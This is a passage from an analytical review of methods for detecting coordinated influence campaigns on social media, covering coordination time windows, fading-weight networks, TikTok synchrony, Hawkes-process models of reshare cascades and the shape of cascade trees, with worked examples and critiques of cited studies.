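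In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) ran a broader test on 14 campaigns with known members. They linked accounts that reshared the same post within windows of ten seconds, one minute, 15 minutes, one hour, six hours, 12 hours and one day. They merged each window with the next, divided the accounts into groups with the Louvain algorithm, and checked how many members of each group belonged to the campaign.

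Short windows usually produced the purest groups. At ten seconds, precision was often very high, and it generally fell as the windows grew longer and ordinary users who had reshared the same posts joined the groups. But short windows only help if the campaign acts that quickly, so Panayiotou and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of windows in which at least one group consisted mostly of campaign accounts. Even with short windows, coverage was above 80% in two datasets, one labelled Egypt and the UAE and the other Ghana and Nigeria. It was close to zero for an Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, so an investigator who used only short windows would hardly have seen those two.

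The precision figures are probably higher than an investigator could expect in practice, because the researchers calculated them only for windows that contained a group with a majority of campaign accounts. An investigator without a list of campaign members couldn't exclude the windows in which all the groups were innocent.

Longer windows also leave far more groups to inspect. In one Chinese campaign's data, the average number of groups rose from 2.9 per ten-second window to 576 per one-day window. The typical group still contained only a tiny share of the accounts, so the longer windows produced more small groups instead of merging the accounts into a few large ones.

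In the Egypt and UAE data, the largest group in each one-minute window consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts for most of the campaign, but its members rarely reshared more than one post in common within the same window. A rule that required several shared posts would have discarded many of these links. With 12-hour windows, the average link in that campaign's groups represented about 31 shared posts. The minimum number of co-actions therefore has to change with the length of the window.

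Panayiotou and colleagues tried overlapping the windows by 50% and 80%, but neither consistently improved precision or recall. This may be partly because they merged neighbouring windows, which already reunites many of the actions that a boundary separates. They also studied only reshares and one grouping algorithm, so overlap could matter more in other designs.

Longer windows also take more time to search. Weber and Falzon (2021), in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, timed the search for shared retweets among 1.5 million tweets from the four days of the 2020 Republican National Convention. The search took under five minutes with ten-second windows and almost nine hours with 15-minute windows.

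### What a merged network hides

Most studies add up the connections between accounts from all the time windows to make one network, which discards the order of events. Weber and Falzon give an example with three accounts. A and B share a link in January, and B and C share a different link in June. In the merged network, all three belong to the same connected component, although A and C are connected only because each once shared a link with B.

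Counting co-actions also does not show who acted first. Weber and Falzon looked for pairs of accounts that retweeted the same tweets within ten seconds of each other more than ten times during the Republican convention. One group surrounded @TrumpWarRoom, an official Trump campaign account. Three accounts in the group matched its retweets 171 times in four days, always retweeting after it did. The researchers call such accounts cheerleaders.

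The order is very unlikely to be an accident. If it were as random as a coin toss, even the least active of the three accounts, with 18 matches, would come second every time only once in about 260,000 trials. A bot detector also rated all three as probably automated. But the researchers could not tell whether the three were deceptive or devoted supporters using software. The account at the centre may not have known about them, so a link in the network doesn't prove that both accounts are coordinating.

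Cheerleaders can also avoid links with each other. If four of them take turns resharing whatever a central account reshares, each is linked to the centre but not to the others, so the network looks like a star. Ordinary activity can produce the same shape. The Australian election data contained stars that grew with the length of the window, and Weber and Falzon thought it unlikely that all the outer accounts were cheerleaders. They suggest that a very active account had retweeted tweets that many other people also retweeted.

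### Replacing the window with a fading weight

A time window treats gaps just inside and just outside its limit as completely different. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace it with a weight that fades as the gap grows. The strength of the link between accounts u and v is

w(u,v) = Σₖ Σ_Δt e^(−β·Δt) / (nₖ − 1).

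The first sum covers every item k, such as a hashtag, that both accounts used. The second covers the time gaps Δt from each account's use of the item to the other account's next use of it, in both directions. The number nₖ is how many accounts used the item, so popular items count for less. The decay rate β controls how quickly the evidence fades.

Suppose one account uses a hashtag at 12:00 and 12:10, and another uses it at 12:02. The gaps are two minutes and eight minutes. With β = 0.1 per minute, they contribute 0.82 and 0.45, which add up to 1.27. If five accounts used the hashtag, the link's strength is 1.27/4, or about 0.32. If 501 accounts used it, the strength is about 0.0025. Neither gap would fit in a one-minute window, while a ten-minute window could count both in full.

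Iannucci and colleagues build separate layers of links for hashtags, reshares, mentions and web links, each with its own decay rate. They do this partly because people may react at different speeds in each layer, and partly because an operator could hide coordinated hashtags in a combined network by having the same accounts perform thousands of irrelevant actions of another type. They then use the Leiden algorithm to look for groups across all the layers.

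Iannucci and colleagues choose the decay rate for a layer by trying values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that produces the highest modularity. This requires no list of known campaign accounts, a major advantage in the search for new campaigns. But high modularity only means that the accounts divide neatly into groups. The researchers acknowledge that the algorithm places every account in some group, including genuine users whose links arose by chance.

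They first tried the method on simulated data with six coordinated accounts and 40 ordinary ones. It separated the two sets perfectly in every test except a single-layer simulation in which the coordinated accounts took turns being active. There, it split the coordinated accounts into two groups. However, the simulated ordinary accounts acted at uniformly random times over seven days, with no common night or lunch hour. The simulations therefore left out the innocent coincidences that daily cycles create.

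The benchmark on real data is more informative. Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 datasets with known campaign accounts. Their main measure was weighted precision, Σ nₖpₖ² / Σ nₖpₖ, where nₖ is now the size of group k and pₖ is the share of its members that belong to the campaign. This is the average of pₖ across groups, weighted by the number of campaign accounts in each. Groups with only one member count as zero in both sums, so the measure ignores campaign accounts left ungrouped, and a method can score well after finding only a few of them.

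The table shows the average rank of some of the methods. A rank of 1 would mean a method came first on every dataset.

| Method | Rank on weighted precision | Rank across all six measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fading weights, four layers | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Same mention within five minutes | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Same hashtag within five minutes | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Fading weights, reshares only | 5.85 | 5.67 |
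| Reshare within 60 seconds of the original | 11.08 | 10.56 |
| Reshare within 10 seconds of the original | 13.65 | 12.87 |
| Same reshares within seven days | 15.35 | 15.04 |

The four-layer method narrowly came first on weighted precision, but a simple five-minute window on mentions did better overall. The stronger argument for fading weights is that investigators rarely know in advance whether a campaign will use mentions, hashtags or reshares, or how quickly it will act.

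Panayiotou and colleagues found that the Armenian campaign hardly showed up in short time windows. In the benchmark, rules that looked for reshares within 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the original caught essentially none of its accounts. With fading weights on reshares, the best group contained 55% of the campaign's accounts and no others.

The four-layer method was much less successful at finding whole campaigns. Its best group for the UAE campaign was also completely pure, but it held only 3% of the campaign's accounts. Iannucci and colleagues think that combining the layers can break up groups that are intact within a single layer. A small pure group may give an investigator a useful lead, but it gives little indication of the campaign's size.

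### Synchrony on TikTok

Most of this research uses data from Twitter, where resharing is common and easy to observe. On TikTok, researchers can see few reposts, and the recommendation system can show a video to millions of people who don't follow its author. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the coordination network to 793,000 videos about the US presidential election, posted by 238,000 accounts in August and September 2024.

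They divided time into intervals of about five minutes and recorded the intervals in which each account posted a video. They then compared the accounts using TF-IDF and cosine similarity, as Pacheco and colleagues had done with 30-minute intervals. They kept only the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts, and then only the 5% of accounts with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for accounts with strong links to other high-scoring accounts.

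Four groups remained in August. One promoted a presidential candidate, whom the researchers do not name. Another posed as news outlets, and TikTok later suspended most of its accounts. A third sold merchandise to supporters of both parties, and the last reposted financial videos while imitating a popular stock-market account. In September there were two main groups, one promoting the other candidate and one asking for donations to families in Gaza. The researchers suspected the donation appeals were deceptive.

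The researchers had already identified some of the accounts in the August candidate group because they linked to the same website. The timing network added accounts that behaved the same way but didn't post the link. In the September candidate group, 38.2% of the accounts had also appeared in a search for identical hashtag sequences.

Several other signals led only to activity that the researchers judged organic:

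- **Duets and stitches.** These features let people put their own video beside or after someone else's. The accounts that used them on the same videos were mostly giving their own political opinions, often to criticise a candidate.
- **Video replies.** Accounts that replied to the same users formed a cluster of committed partisans, but they showed no synchronised posting and had no unusual overlap in their profiles.
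- **Similar comments.** Many people who wrote similar comments had watched the same news videos.
- **Similar speech.** Transcripts matched so often that the network stayed dense even after strict filtering, because people reused the same clips of rallies and news programmes.

On TikTok, then, similarity in meaning mainly flagged people who were reacting to the same events.

The researchers had no list of known campaign accounts, so they could not measure precision or recall. They decided which groups were inauthentic by looking for further evidence, such as duplicated videos, near-identical usernames and shared watermarks. They judged the partisans organic partly because that evidence was missing. They could have also judged a campaign organic if it gave each account its own name, profile and AI-written script, and staggered its replies.

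## Can the timing of an audience's response expose a campaign?

A careful operator may leave nothing suspicious in the accounts themselves, but the campaign still has to draw a response from people the operator doesn't control. Kong, Calderon and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* that this response could expose the campaign, because operatives design their posts to provoke particular reactions.

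Researchers looked for the audience's response in cascades, each made up of an original post and all the reshares that descend from it. To compare how cascades grow, they need a model of how one share leads to another, and most use the Hawkes process.

### The Hawkes process

A Hawkes process is a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use a version of it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a cascade, the events are the original post and its reshares. The expected rate of events at time t is

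λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ n*·g(t − tᵢ),

where the sum covers every event that has already happened, and tᵢ is the time of event i.

The background rate, μ, covers events that no earlier event in the data triggered. If people find an article on a newspaper's website and post the link, those posts belong to the background rate.

The decay function, g, describes how an event's influence fades. The area under its curve is 1, so it determines when responses arrive but not how many there are. A common choice is g(τ) = θe^(−θτ), where τ is the time since the event and 1/θ is the average delay. Another is a power law, which fades more slowly, so a few responses can arrive days later.

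The branching factor, n*, is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. In a cascade, this is the average number of reshares that each share triggers.

For example, suppose the background rate is one event per hour, the branching factor is 0.5 and the average delay is 30 minutes. An event ten minutes ago then adds 0.72 events per hour to the current rate, and an event an hour ago adds 0.14. The total rate is about 1.9 per hour, and it falls back toward 1 if nothing else happens.

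The branching factor also gives the expected size of a cascade. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) derives it by counting generations. One post triggers n* reshares on average, those trigger n*² more, and so on. If n* is below 1, the expected total is 1 + n* + n*² + … = 1/(1 − n*). If n* is above 1, the cascade can grow without limit in the model, though a real one eventually runs out of people.

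### Two cascades of the same size

A post that spreads from reader to reader with a branching factor of 0.984 reaches an average final size of 1/(1 − 0.984) = 62.5 posts. Suppose another post gets 50 scripted reshares at once from accounts that an operator controls, but real people respond weakly, with a branching factor of 0.2. Each of the 51 initial posts leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 posts, counting itself, so the average final size is 63.75.

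The totals are almost equal, but the timing is very different. If the average delay is 30 minutes in both cases and the decay is exponential, the expected number of posts after t minutes is

m[1 + (n*/(1 − n*))(1 − e^(−(1 − n*)t/30))],

where m is the number of initial posts.

| Time since the start | Spread from reader to reader | 50 scripted reshares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 51 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 61 |
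| 1 day | 34 | 64 |
| 1 week | 62 | 64 |

This example takes the branching factors as known, but an investigator has to estimate them from the cascades. Kong, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Describing and Predicting Online Items with Reshare Cascades*, show that, for finished cascades, the best estimate of the branching factor depends only on the final sizes, and the estimate of the decay function depends only on the times between events. For a single cascade of N posts, the estimated branching factor is (N − 1)/N.

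A cascade of 64 posts therefore gets 63/64 = 0.984, whether readers or a script produced it. Because every reshare descends from the original post, models of reshares usually set the background rate to zero, and so they treat scripted reshares as genuine responses. The script changes only the estimated decay function, which looks like that of an audience that reacted almost instantly and then lost interest.

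The sizes of many cascades provide another clue. For each initial post, the variance of cascade size is n*/(1 − n*)³, where n* is the branching factor. When n* is 0.984, the standard deviation is about 490 posts. More than half of these cascades would end with one reshare or none, while a few would grow into the thousands. The scripted cascades would have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 posts. An account whose cascades nearly always ended at about 64 posts would therefore look odd, but only if the operator used the same number of accounts each time.

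### Innocent audiences differ too

A low branching factor isn't suspicious. In two of the three collections of cascades in *SIR-Hawkes* (2017), the most common value was about 0.2, the same as in the scripted example.

A fast start can also have an innocent cause. A celebrity's post may gather hundreds of reshares in minutes because many followers see it at once. Rizoiu and colleagues allow for this by weighting each event by the user's influence. After that adjustment, a sudden burst around an account with few followers is harder to explain.

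Response timing also varies between audiences. Kong, Ram and Rizoiu (2021), in *Evently*, took two Twitter accounts and fitted one model to all the cascades each had started. Responses to an account that posted quotations from a Filipino author came quickly and soon faded, while responses to one devoted to a K-pop singer lasted longer. Nothing suggests that either account belonged to a campaign.

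*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, suggests looking at the background rate, which a network of bots pushes up. The survey treats a simultaneous jump in this rate among unrelated groups of users as a strong sign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. But a major news event would cause the same jump.

### Earlier studies of Russian trolls

Researchers first applied Hawkes processes to Russian influence campaigns to measure the campaigns' effect, not to detect them. In *Disinformation Warfare* (2018), Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues studied 27,000 tweets from about 1,000 accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency. They modelled four groups: these accounts, other Twitter users, Reddit, and the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. For each web link, the model estimated how many further posts of the link in one group resulted from a post in another.

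By this estimate, the Russian accounts caused only 0.01% of other Twitter users' posts of these links, 0.62% of those on Reddit and 0.93% of those on 4chan. Their influence was larger for links to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and on Twitter it was about four times as large as for other news sources.

A follow-up, *Who Let The Trolls Out* (2018), used the larger collections of Russian and Iranian accounts that Twitter had released. Its estimate of the Russian share of posts on the rest of Twitter was 1.29%, more than 100 times the earlier figure. The two studies used different accounts and links, so the gap shows how strongly such estimates depend on those choices, and doesn't mean that either calculation was wrong.

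A Hawkes process can also overestimate influence when two groups respond to a common cause. If Russian accounts post a story at noon and Reddit users independently find it at 12:20, the model may attribute the Reddit posts to the Russian accounts.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours*, tried to detect coordinated accounts from their influence on one another. They used 312 Russian accounts and 1,713 ordinary accounts that had discussed the 2016 US election. Each sequence of events consisted of a post and the replies and retweets that followed, recorded only by time and account name. They then used a Hawkes process to estimate how strongly each account's activity triggered each other account's.

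The researchers got an AUC of 0.694 when they grouped accounts by these estimates, and 0.925 when they trained a classifier on accounts they had already identified as Russian or ordinary. Their own model, which replaces the fixed formula with a neural network while also looking for unusual groups of accounts, reached 0.935 without any labels. It found 61% of the Russian accounts, and 91% of the accounts it flagged were Russian.

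The estimated influence was strongest between pairs of Russian accounts, where it also faded faster than between ordinary accounts. This fits a group whose members react to each other quickly and briefly. The method therefore depends on the campaign's accounts responding to each other, and it may not work if the operator keeps them from interacting.

The researchers also applied their model to 119,298 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19, a dataset with no labelled campaigns. Twitter had suspended about 12% of the accounts in the two groups that the model singled out, compared with 7.5% overall. The difference is modest, and Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, including ordinary spam.

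### The Transformer Hawkes study

Kong, Calderon and colleagues presented the best-known test of reaction timing in 2023. They selected accounts linked to Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia from those Twitter had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. The data run from November 2010 to August 2020.

The researchers also needed ordinary users for comparison. When Twitter suspends an account, the account's posts and other people's retweets of them disappear, so the researchers searched an archived 1% sample of all tweets for retweet cascades involving the removed accounts. They treated other users in these cascades as organic if Twitter had not removed them, and drew 10,000 whose follower counts matched those of the operatives. The full collection had 32,486 users, 19.5 million cascades and 22.8 million tweets.

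A 1% sample misses most retweets, but each retweet in it records how many times people had retweeted the original by then. If one retweet shows a count of 10 and the next one in the sample shows 25, 14 others happened in between, at unknown times. Statisticians call such data interval-censored, because they give the number of events in each interval but not their exact times.

The researchers' model uses both kinds of information. For a retweet with a known time, it calculates how likely a retweet was at that moment. For a gap, it compares the number of missing retweets with the number it predicted. It replaces the fixed decay function with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which can learn more complicated effects of past events.

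In a test on simulated cascades, the model could still separate two types of Hawkes process almost perfectly after the researchers deleted 90% of the events. However, each group it compared had 500 cascades, and the simulations followed exact formulas, which real audiences don't.

For the main test, the researchers combined all the cascades each user had taken part in. They trained the model on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The model classified each user as Russian, Iranian, Saudi or organic. They measured success with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. They also ran tests on the categories of YouTube videos and on whether news publishers were reputable or controversial.

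| Model | Video category | News publisher | Operative or organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler Hawkes model from 2020 | 0.488 | 0.675 | 0.968 |
| Earlier transformer model | 0.469 | 0.823 | 0.983 |
| New model, without missing counts | 0.495 | 0.840 | 0.985 |
| New model | 0.499 | – | 0.987 |
| New model, with prior training on unlabelled tweets | 0.503 | 0.853 | 0.987 |

The news data had no missing counts to add. Prior training on tweets about YouTube videos from 2016 did not improve the score for operatives.

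The model's internal descriptions of the Russian accounts also fell into three clusters. The researchers checked these clusters against hashtags, which the model had not used. For each pair of accounts, they divided the number of hashtags both had used by the number either had used. The result averaged 0.133 for accounts in the same cluster and 0.064 for accounts in different ones. Accounts in two of the clusters tweeted heavily on 18 and 19 July 2014, just after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, and blamed Ukraine for the attack. One of these clusters then continued in Russian, while the other switched to English and mixed inspirational quotes with political messages. The researchers suggest that the clusters may have been separate units of the Russian operation.

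### What the 0.987 rests on

A macro-F1 of 0.987 is close to perfect, but, as in the test by Ariyarathne and colleagues, the model had already been trained on other members of the same campaigns. A harder test would be to train it on two countries' campaigns and measure how well it detects the third's.

The test also treated Twitter's removals as ground truth, so it counted any operative Twitter had missed as an organic user. More than two-thirds of the users in the test were operatives, although operatives are rare in practice.

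Most of the success also didn't depend on the new model, since the simpler one from 2020 scored 0.968. The simpler model describes a user's cascades as a mixture of several Hawkes processes, each with its own branching factor or decay function, and passes the mixture's parameters to a standard classifier. Two such different models both did very well, so the groups of users probably differ in some obvious way.

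The model may have relied largely on simpler differences than the timing of audience reactions, such as how often a user's cascades contained any observed retweet. The data contained fewer than 1.2 observed tweets per cascade on average, so at least 82% of the cascades had only one, which left no gaps between events to measure. Yet the model scored 0.985 even without the counts of missing retweets.

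The collection process may also have contributed. Twitter released the operatives' tweets, while the researchers found the organic users through the 1% sample. If one set of records was more complete than the other, a model could partly learn to recognise the source of the data.

The cascades also mix the audience's behaviour with the accounts' own. They include posts that a user only reshared, so the model could learn from how quickly the user did so. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that coordinated accounts retweeted much faster than others. Some of the people resharing an operative's posts may also have been operatives. The study therefore shows that cascades contain information about who belongs to a known campaign, but not that this information comes from the reactions of real people.

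### Later tests

No published study appears to have tested reaction timing on a campaign absent from the model's training data, or on any campaign from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is on the timing of the accounts' own actions.

The closest study to this question is *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026). It trained models on the times and types of actions in Twitter's archives of four state-linked operations, then used them, without any labels from Reddit, to rank 96 Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit against ordinary Reddit accounts. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.94. For detectors that relied on post content, the AUC fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 on the new one.

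Most of this success came from the hours when the accounts were active. Another operation kept the same hours, so the models could flag a likely operation but could not reliably identify which one. The number of posts was misleading because its relationship with campaign membership reversed between Twitter and Reddit. Reaction models could face the same problem if audiences respond at different speeds on different platforms. Tian and Rizoiu adjusted for pace by comparing each gap between an account's actions with the normal gaps on its platform. Their labelled data end in 2020, and the operation they looked for on Reddit was already well known.

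Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, address unseen campaigns more directly. They argue that detectors trained on labelled campaigns can't keep up, because operators change their behaviour faster than researchers can label it. Their method trains a neural Hawkes process on the posting times of all accounts, on the assumption that operatives are a small minority. An account gets a suspicious score if its posting times are improbable under the model. A language model then raises or lowers this score based on the account's posts. The combination outperformed other methods on five sets of real campaign data, but it doesn't use the audience's response.

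AI-generated text could also make reaction timing less useful for detection, an effect that can't be seen in the older data. An operator who can generate 50 different posts has less reason to reshare one post 50 times. Each post then starts its own cascade, and if few people reshare it, a model of reshare timing has almost no data to use.

Likes and comments might still provide a signal. *Before It's Too Late* (Tian, Booth and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that forecasts likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions on Facebook from a post's text, information about its author and its early engagement. It could make useful predictions from the first 15 to 30 minutes. An investigator could use such a forecast as a null model and examine posts whose later engagement departs sharply from it. But the researchers built the model to predict how far posts would spread, and did not test whether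 it could identify who was behind them.

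## Does manufactured spread have a different shape?

A cascade is a tree as well as a series of times, because each reshare branches off the post the resharer saw. If scripts and real audiences build different trees, the tree's shape could reveal a campaign whose timestamps are inconclusive.

### Measuring a tree

Researchers usually describe a cascade with four numbers. Size is the number of posts, including the original. Depth is the number of reshares on the longest path from the original. Maximum breadth is the largest number of posts at any one depth. Structural virality, which Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, is the average distance between all pairs of posts, counted in reshare links.

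Suppose nine people all reshare the same original post directly, so the tree is a star. Nine pairs of posts are one step apart and the other 36 pairs are two steps apart, so the average distance is 81/45, or 1.8. If each person instead reshares the previous person's reshare, the tree is a chain. Nine pairs are then one step apart, eight are two steps apart, and so on up to a single pair nine steps apart, which gives an average of 165/45, or about 3.7.

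| Ten-post tree | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Three people reshare the original, and two more reshare each of them | 2 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Chain | 9 | 1 | 3.7 |

A star of size N scores 2 − 2/N, which approaches 2 but never reaches it, while a chain of size N scores (N + 1)/3, which keeps rising as the chain grows.

Goel and colleagues preferred this measure to depth because a single long chain attached to a huge broadcast makes the tree deep. But their measure also gives a high score to two stars joined by a long path, even though nearly everyone got the post from one of two accounts.

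Shape is not worth measuring in the smallest cascades, because two posts can form only one tree and three posts score 1.33 whether they form a star or a chain.

### Why scripted spread should look flat

In the scripted cascade from the previous section, 50 controlled accounts reshare the original post directly, and only about 13 other people join in. Scripted amplification should therefore produce trees that are broad, shallow and quick to grow. If each of the 13 reshares a different controlled account, two posts in the tree are about 2.4 reshare links apart on average. In a Hawkes model where every post has the same chance of attracting reshares, the average for cascades of the same size, 64 posts, is about 8.8, so shape would easily separate the two cases.

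Real audiences rarely behave like that model, because a few accounts have far more followers than the rest. Goel and colleagues tracked about 1.2 billion Twitter postings of links to news, videos, images and petitions over a year. Structural virality was typically low whatever the size of the cascade, and most popular items owed their popularity to one large broadcast. But cascades of any given size ranged from near-stars to trees with many generations.

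Cascades on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, are just as flat. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) puts their median structural virality between 1.97 and 2.26 for cascades of fewer than 3,000 posts. The scripted cascade's 2.4 would be slightly above that range. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) shows two true stories on Weibo, one with 630 posts and a structural virality of about 2, the other with 102 posts and a structural virality of about 7.1. Any newspaper gets a flat tree when its followers reshare it directly, so a flat tree isn't evidence of a script.

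### Where coordinated accounts sit

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* examines where coordinated accounts appear in cascades. Using tweets about the 2019 British general election, the researchers took the 1% of users who retweeted most and classed those whose retweets were exceptionally similar as coordinated. They then rebuilt the cascades of 49,331 tweets that the coordinated accounts had retweeted but not written. Of the 205,277 users who retweeted these tweets, 1,192 were coordinated.

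| Average per account | Coordinated | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the original post | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes before retweeting | 259 | 354 |
| Direct reshares attracted | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts were closer to the original and faster, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference in reshares attracted is weak evidence because the gap was only 0.08, while the coordinated figure had a standard deviation of 0.12 when the researchers resampled the data.

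As a null model, the researchers shuffled the coordinated labels among the accounts while keeping the same proportions. Coordinated accounts were more concentrated in small cascades in the real data than in the shuffled data. The researchers infer that coordination helps a post at the start and that ordinary users drive the later stages. However, their similarity measure gave popular tweets less weight, so accounts that shared obscure tweets were more likely to count as coordinated. That alone would concentrate coordinated accounts in small cascades, and shuffling the labels doesn't remove the effect.

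They also report that the share of mixed links, which join a coordinated account to an ordinary one, rises with the share of coordinated accounts in a cascade until coordinated accounts make up about 50%, then levels off. They conclude that adding coordinated accounts beyond this saturation point brings no further benefit. But a mixed link may only mean that a coordinated account retweeted an ordinary one. Mixed links would multiply even if every coordinated account retweeted an ordinary author directly and nobody responded. The curve therefore doesn't show how many ordinary people the coordinated accounts influenced.

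None of these cascades began with a coordinated account. The best evidence on posts that campaign accounts wrote themselves comes from *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (Salamanos and Iordanou, 2020). The paper studied tweets from the seven weeks before the vote and kept cascades with at least 100 different retweeters. Accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed campaigns started 423 of these cascades, and other users started 45,986.

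The campaign cascades were not all flat. The highest-scoring one had a structural virality of 13.95, and 138 cascades from outside the campaign scored higher. A random sample of 423 cascades, the number the campaign produced, would include about one that scored that high, so the campaign's cascades look no different from the rest at this extreme. Among the largest cascades, the flat ones mostly came from ordinary users, while some of the campaign's were deep. Salamanos and Iordanou suggest that the campaign's audience was a dense community whose members retweeted each other. Only 12 accounts started all 423 cascades, so the pattern may reflect a few unusual audiences. Still, it contradicts the simple hypothesis, since a campaign that reaches real people also gains branches from their retweets.

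### How much influence did the accounts have?

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* reuses the British cascades but measures influence differently. It counts the ordinary accounts directly below a coordinated one in the tree, then divides that number by the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from any positions in that tree. An algorithm finds this maximum by working up from the ends of the branches, recording the best result for each subtree with and without a coordinated account at its top.

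In the middle tree of the first table, a coordinated account that reshares the original reaches two ordinary accounts. The author has the best position and reaches three, so the ratio is 0.67. In the star, a single coordinated resharer reaches nobody, while the author reaches nine, so the ratio is zero.

The researchers calculated the ratio for 4,116 cascades with at least 15 posts. It was high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts, and fell to about 10% as cascades and the number of coordinated accounts grew. They suggest that the coordination may have been ineffective or that the detection method may have picked the wrong accounts. Part of the low score was also inevitable, because the maximum allows a coordinated account to be the author of the original post, and none ever was. In flat trees, that position counts for more than all the others combined.

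The same researchers reached a very different result for campaigns that Twitter had exposed. For these, they had networks of who retweeted whom, but no individual cascades. They simulated a message spreading from the campaign accounts. Each newly reached account had one chance to pass it to each neighbour, with a probability of 0.3. For comparison, they also started the message from an equal number of accounts in the network's densest core, and from random accounts.

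The campaign accounts usually spread the message further than random accounts did. They also outperformed the core accounts in most of the Iranian networks and in those for Ecuador and Cuba, but did relatively worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai networks. The number of campaign accounts doesn't seem to explain the differences, since its correlation with relative performance was only 0.14.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers extracted one tree from each network and calculated the first ratio again. The ratio was mostly high, unlike the British result. But each tree combined retweets of many different posts, so it shows who tends to retweet whom, not how any one post spread. Campaign accounts could also sit above ordinary ones in these trees as authors, which the British data ruled out. Both calculations start from a list of campaign accounts, so they can measure a known campaign's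 reach but can't find an unknown campaign.

### The confound of size

The best-known claim about cascade shape concerns false news. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, all of claims that six fact-checking organisations had judged. True stories never went deeper than 10 retweets, while the deepest 0.01% of false cascades went beyond 19. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, but the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False cascades were broader and had higher structural virality.

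These differences are not independent, because a cascade with more posts has more chances to grow deep and broad. The Hawkes model makes the problem precise. If the number of direct reshares per post follows a Poisson distribution with the branching factor n* as its mean, the probability of a particular tree of N posts is

e^(−N·n*) · (n*)^(N−1) / (c₁! · c₂! · … · c_N!),

where cᵢ is the number of direct reshares of post i. The branching factor n* appears only in the part that is the same for all trees of N posts. Among cascades of equal size, a more infectious story therefore produces exactly the same mix of shapes as a less infectious one. But it produces more large cascades, and large cascades score higher. In this model the average structural virality is about 4 for 16 posts, 9 for 64 posts and 19 for 256 posts.

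Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data from Vosoughi and colleagues by comparing true and false cascades of the same size. Nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. They concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that the main difference is that false news is more infectious. When they compared the videos, images, news stories and petitions that Goel and colleagues had collected, the differences in shape remained, so size doesn't explain every difference between kinds of content.

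Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed essentially the same Twitter cascades with a model that allows for differences between cascades and between users. Resharing declined with depth for all stories, but less for false ones, which suggests that false stories lose less of their appeal as they spread further from the original post. A single branching factor can't describe this difference in how sharing changes with depth, so the debate remains partly unsettled.

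None of this is evidence about influence campaigns. People share false stories because they believe them or find them surprising, and campaigns also post true stories, opinions and, like the Russian accounts in Kong and colleagues' data, inspirational quotes. Vosoughi and colleagues still found that false news spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news after they removed the accounts that a bot detector flagged, so their result is about what people choose to pass on.

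The size problem applies equally to campaigns. But a script, unlike infectiousness, adds direct reshares of the original post without adding any further down the tree, so the tree should be flatter than most trees of equal size. A large following also flattens the tree, so a fair test would compare scripted posts with organic posts from accounts with similar audiences. Neither Salamanos and Iordanou nor the study of the British election made that comparison.

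### Trees that researchers have to guess

All these results depend on knowing who reshared from whom, which outside researchers usually don't know. Twitter, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads credit every reshare to the original author. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) use the term "cascade inference problem" for the task of reconstructing the actual reshare tree. If researchers use the platform's record unchanged, every cascade appears as a star, and its structural virality depends only on its size.

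The most common remedy combines timestamps with follower links. It assumes that each person reshared the item from the account they follow that had most recently posted or reshared it. Vosoughi and colleagues used this rule, as did the study of the British election. Salamanos and Iordanou also used it, but they had no follower lists, so they treated anyone who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted an account as its follower.

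Suppose one operator controls ten accounts that all follow each other. One posts, and the other nine reshare the original directly, at one-minute intervals. The true tree is a star and scores 1.8. The rule assigns each reshare to the account just before it, which produces a chain that scores 3.7, so the coordinated resharing would look like word of mouth.

The assumption about following is also out of date. DeVerna and colleagues cite estimates that at least half of the posts in X's "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

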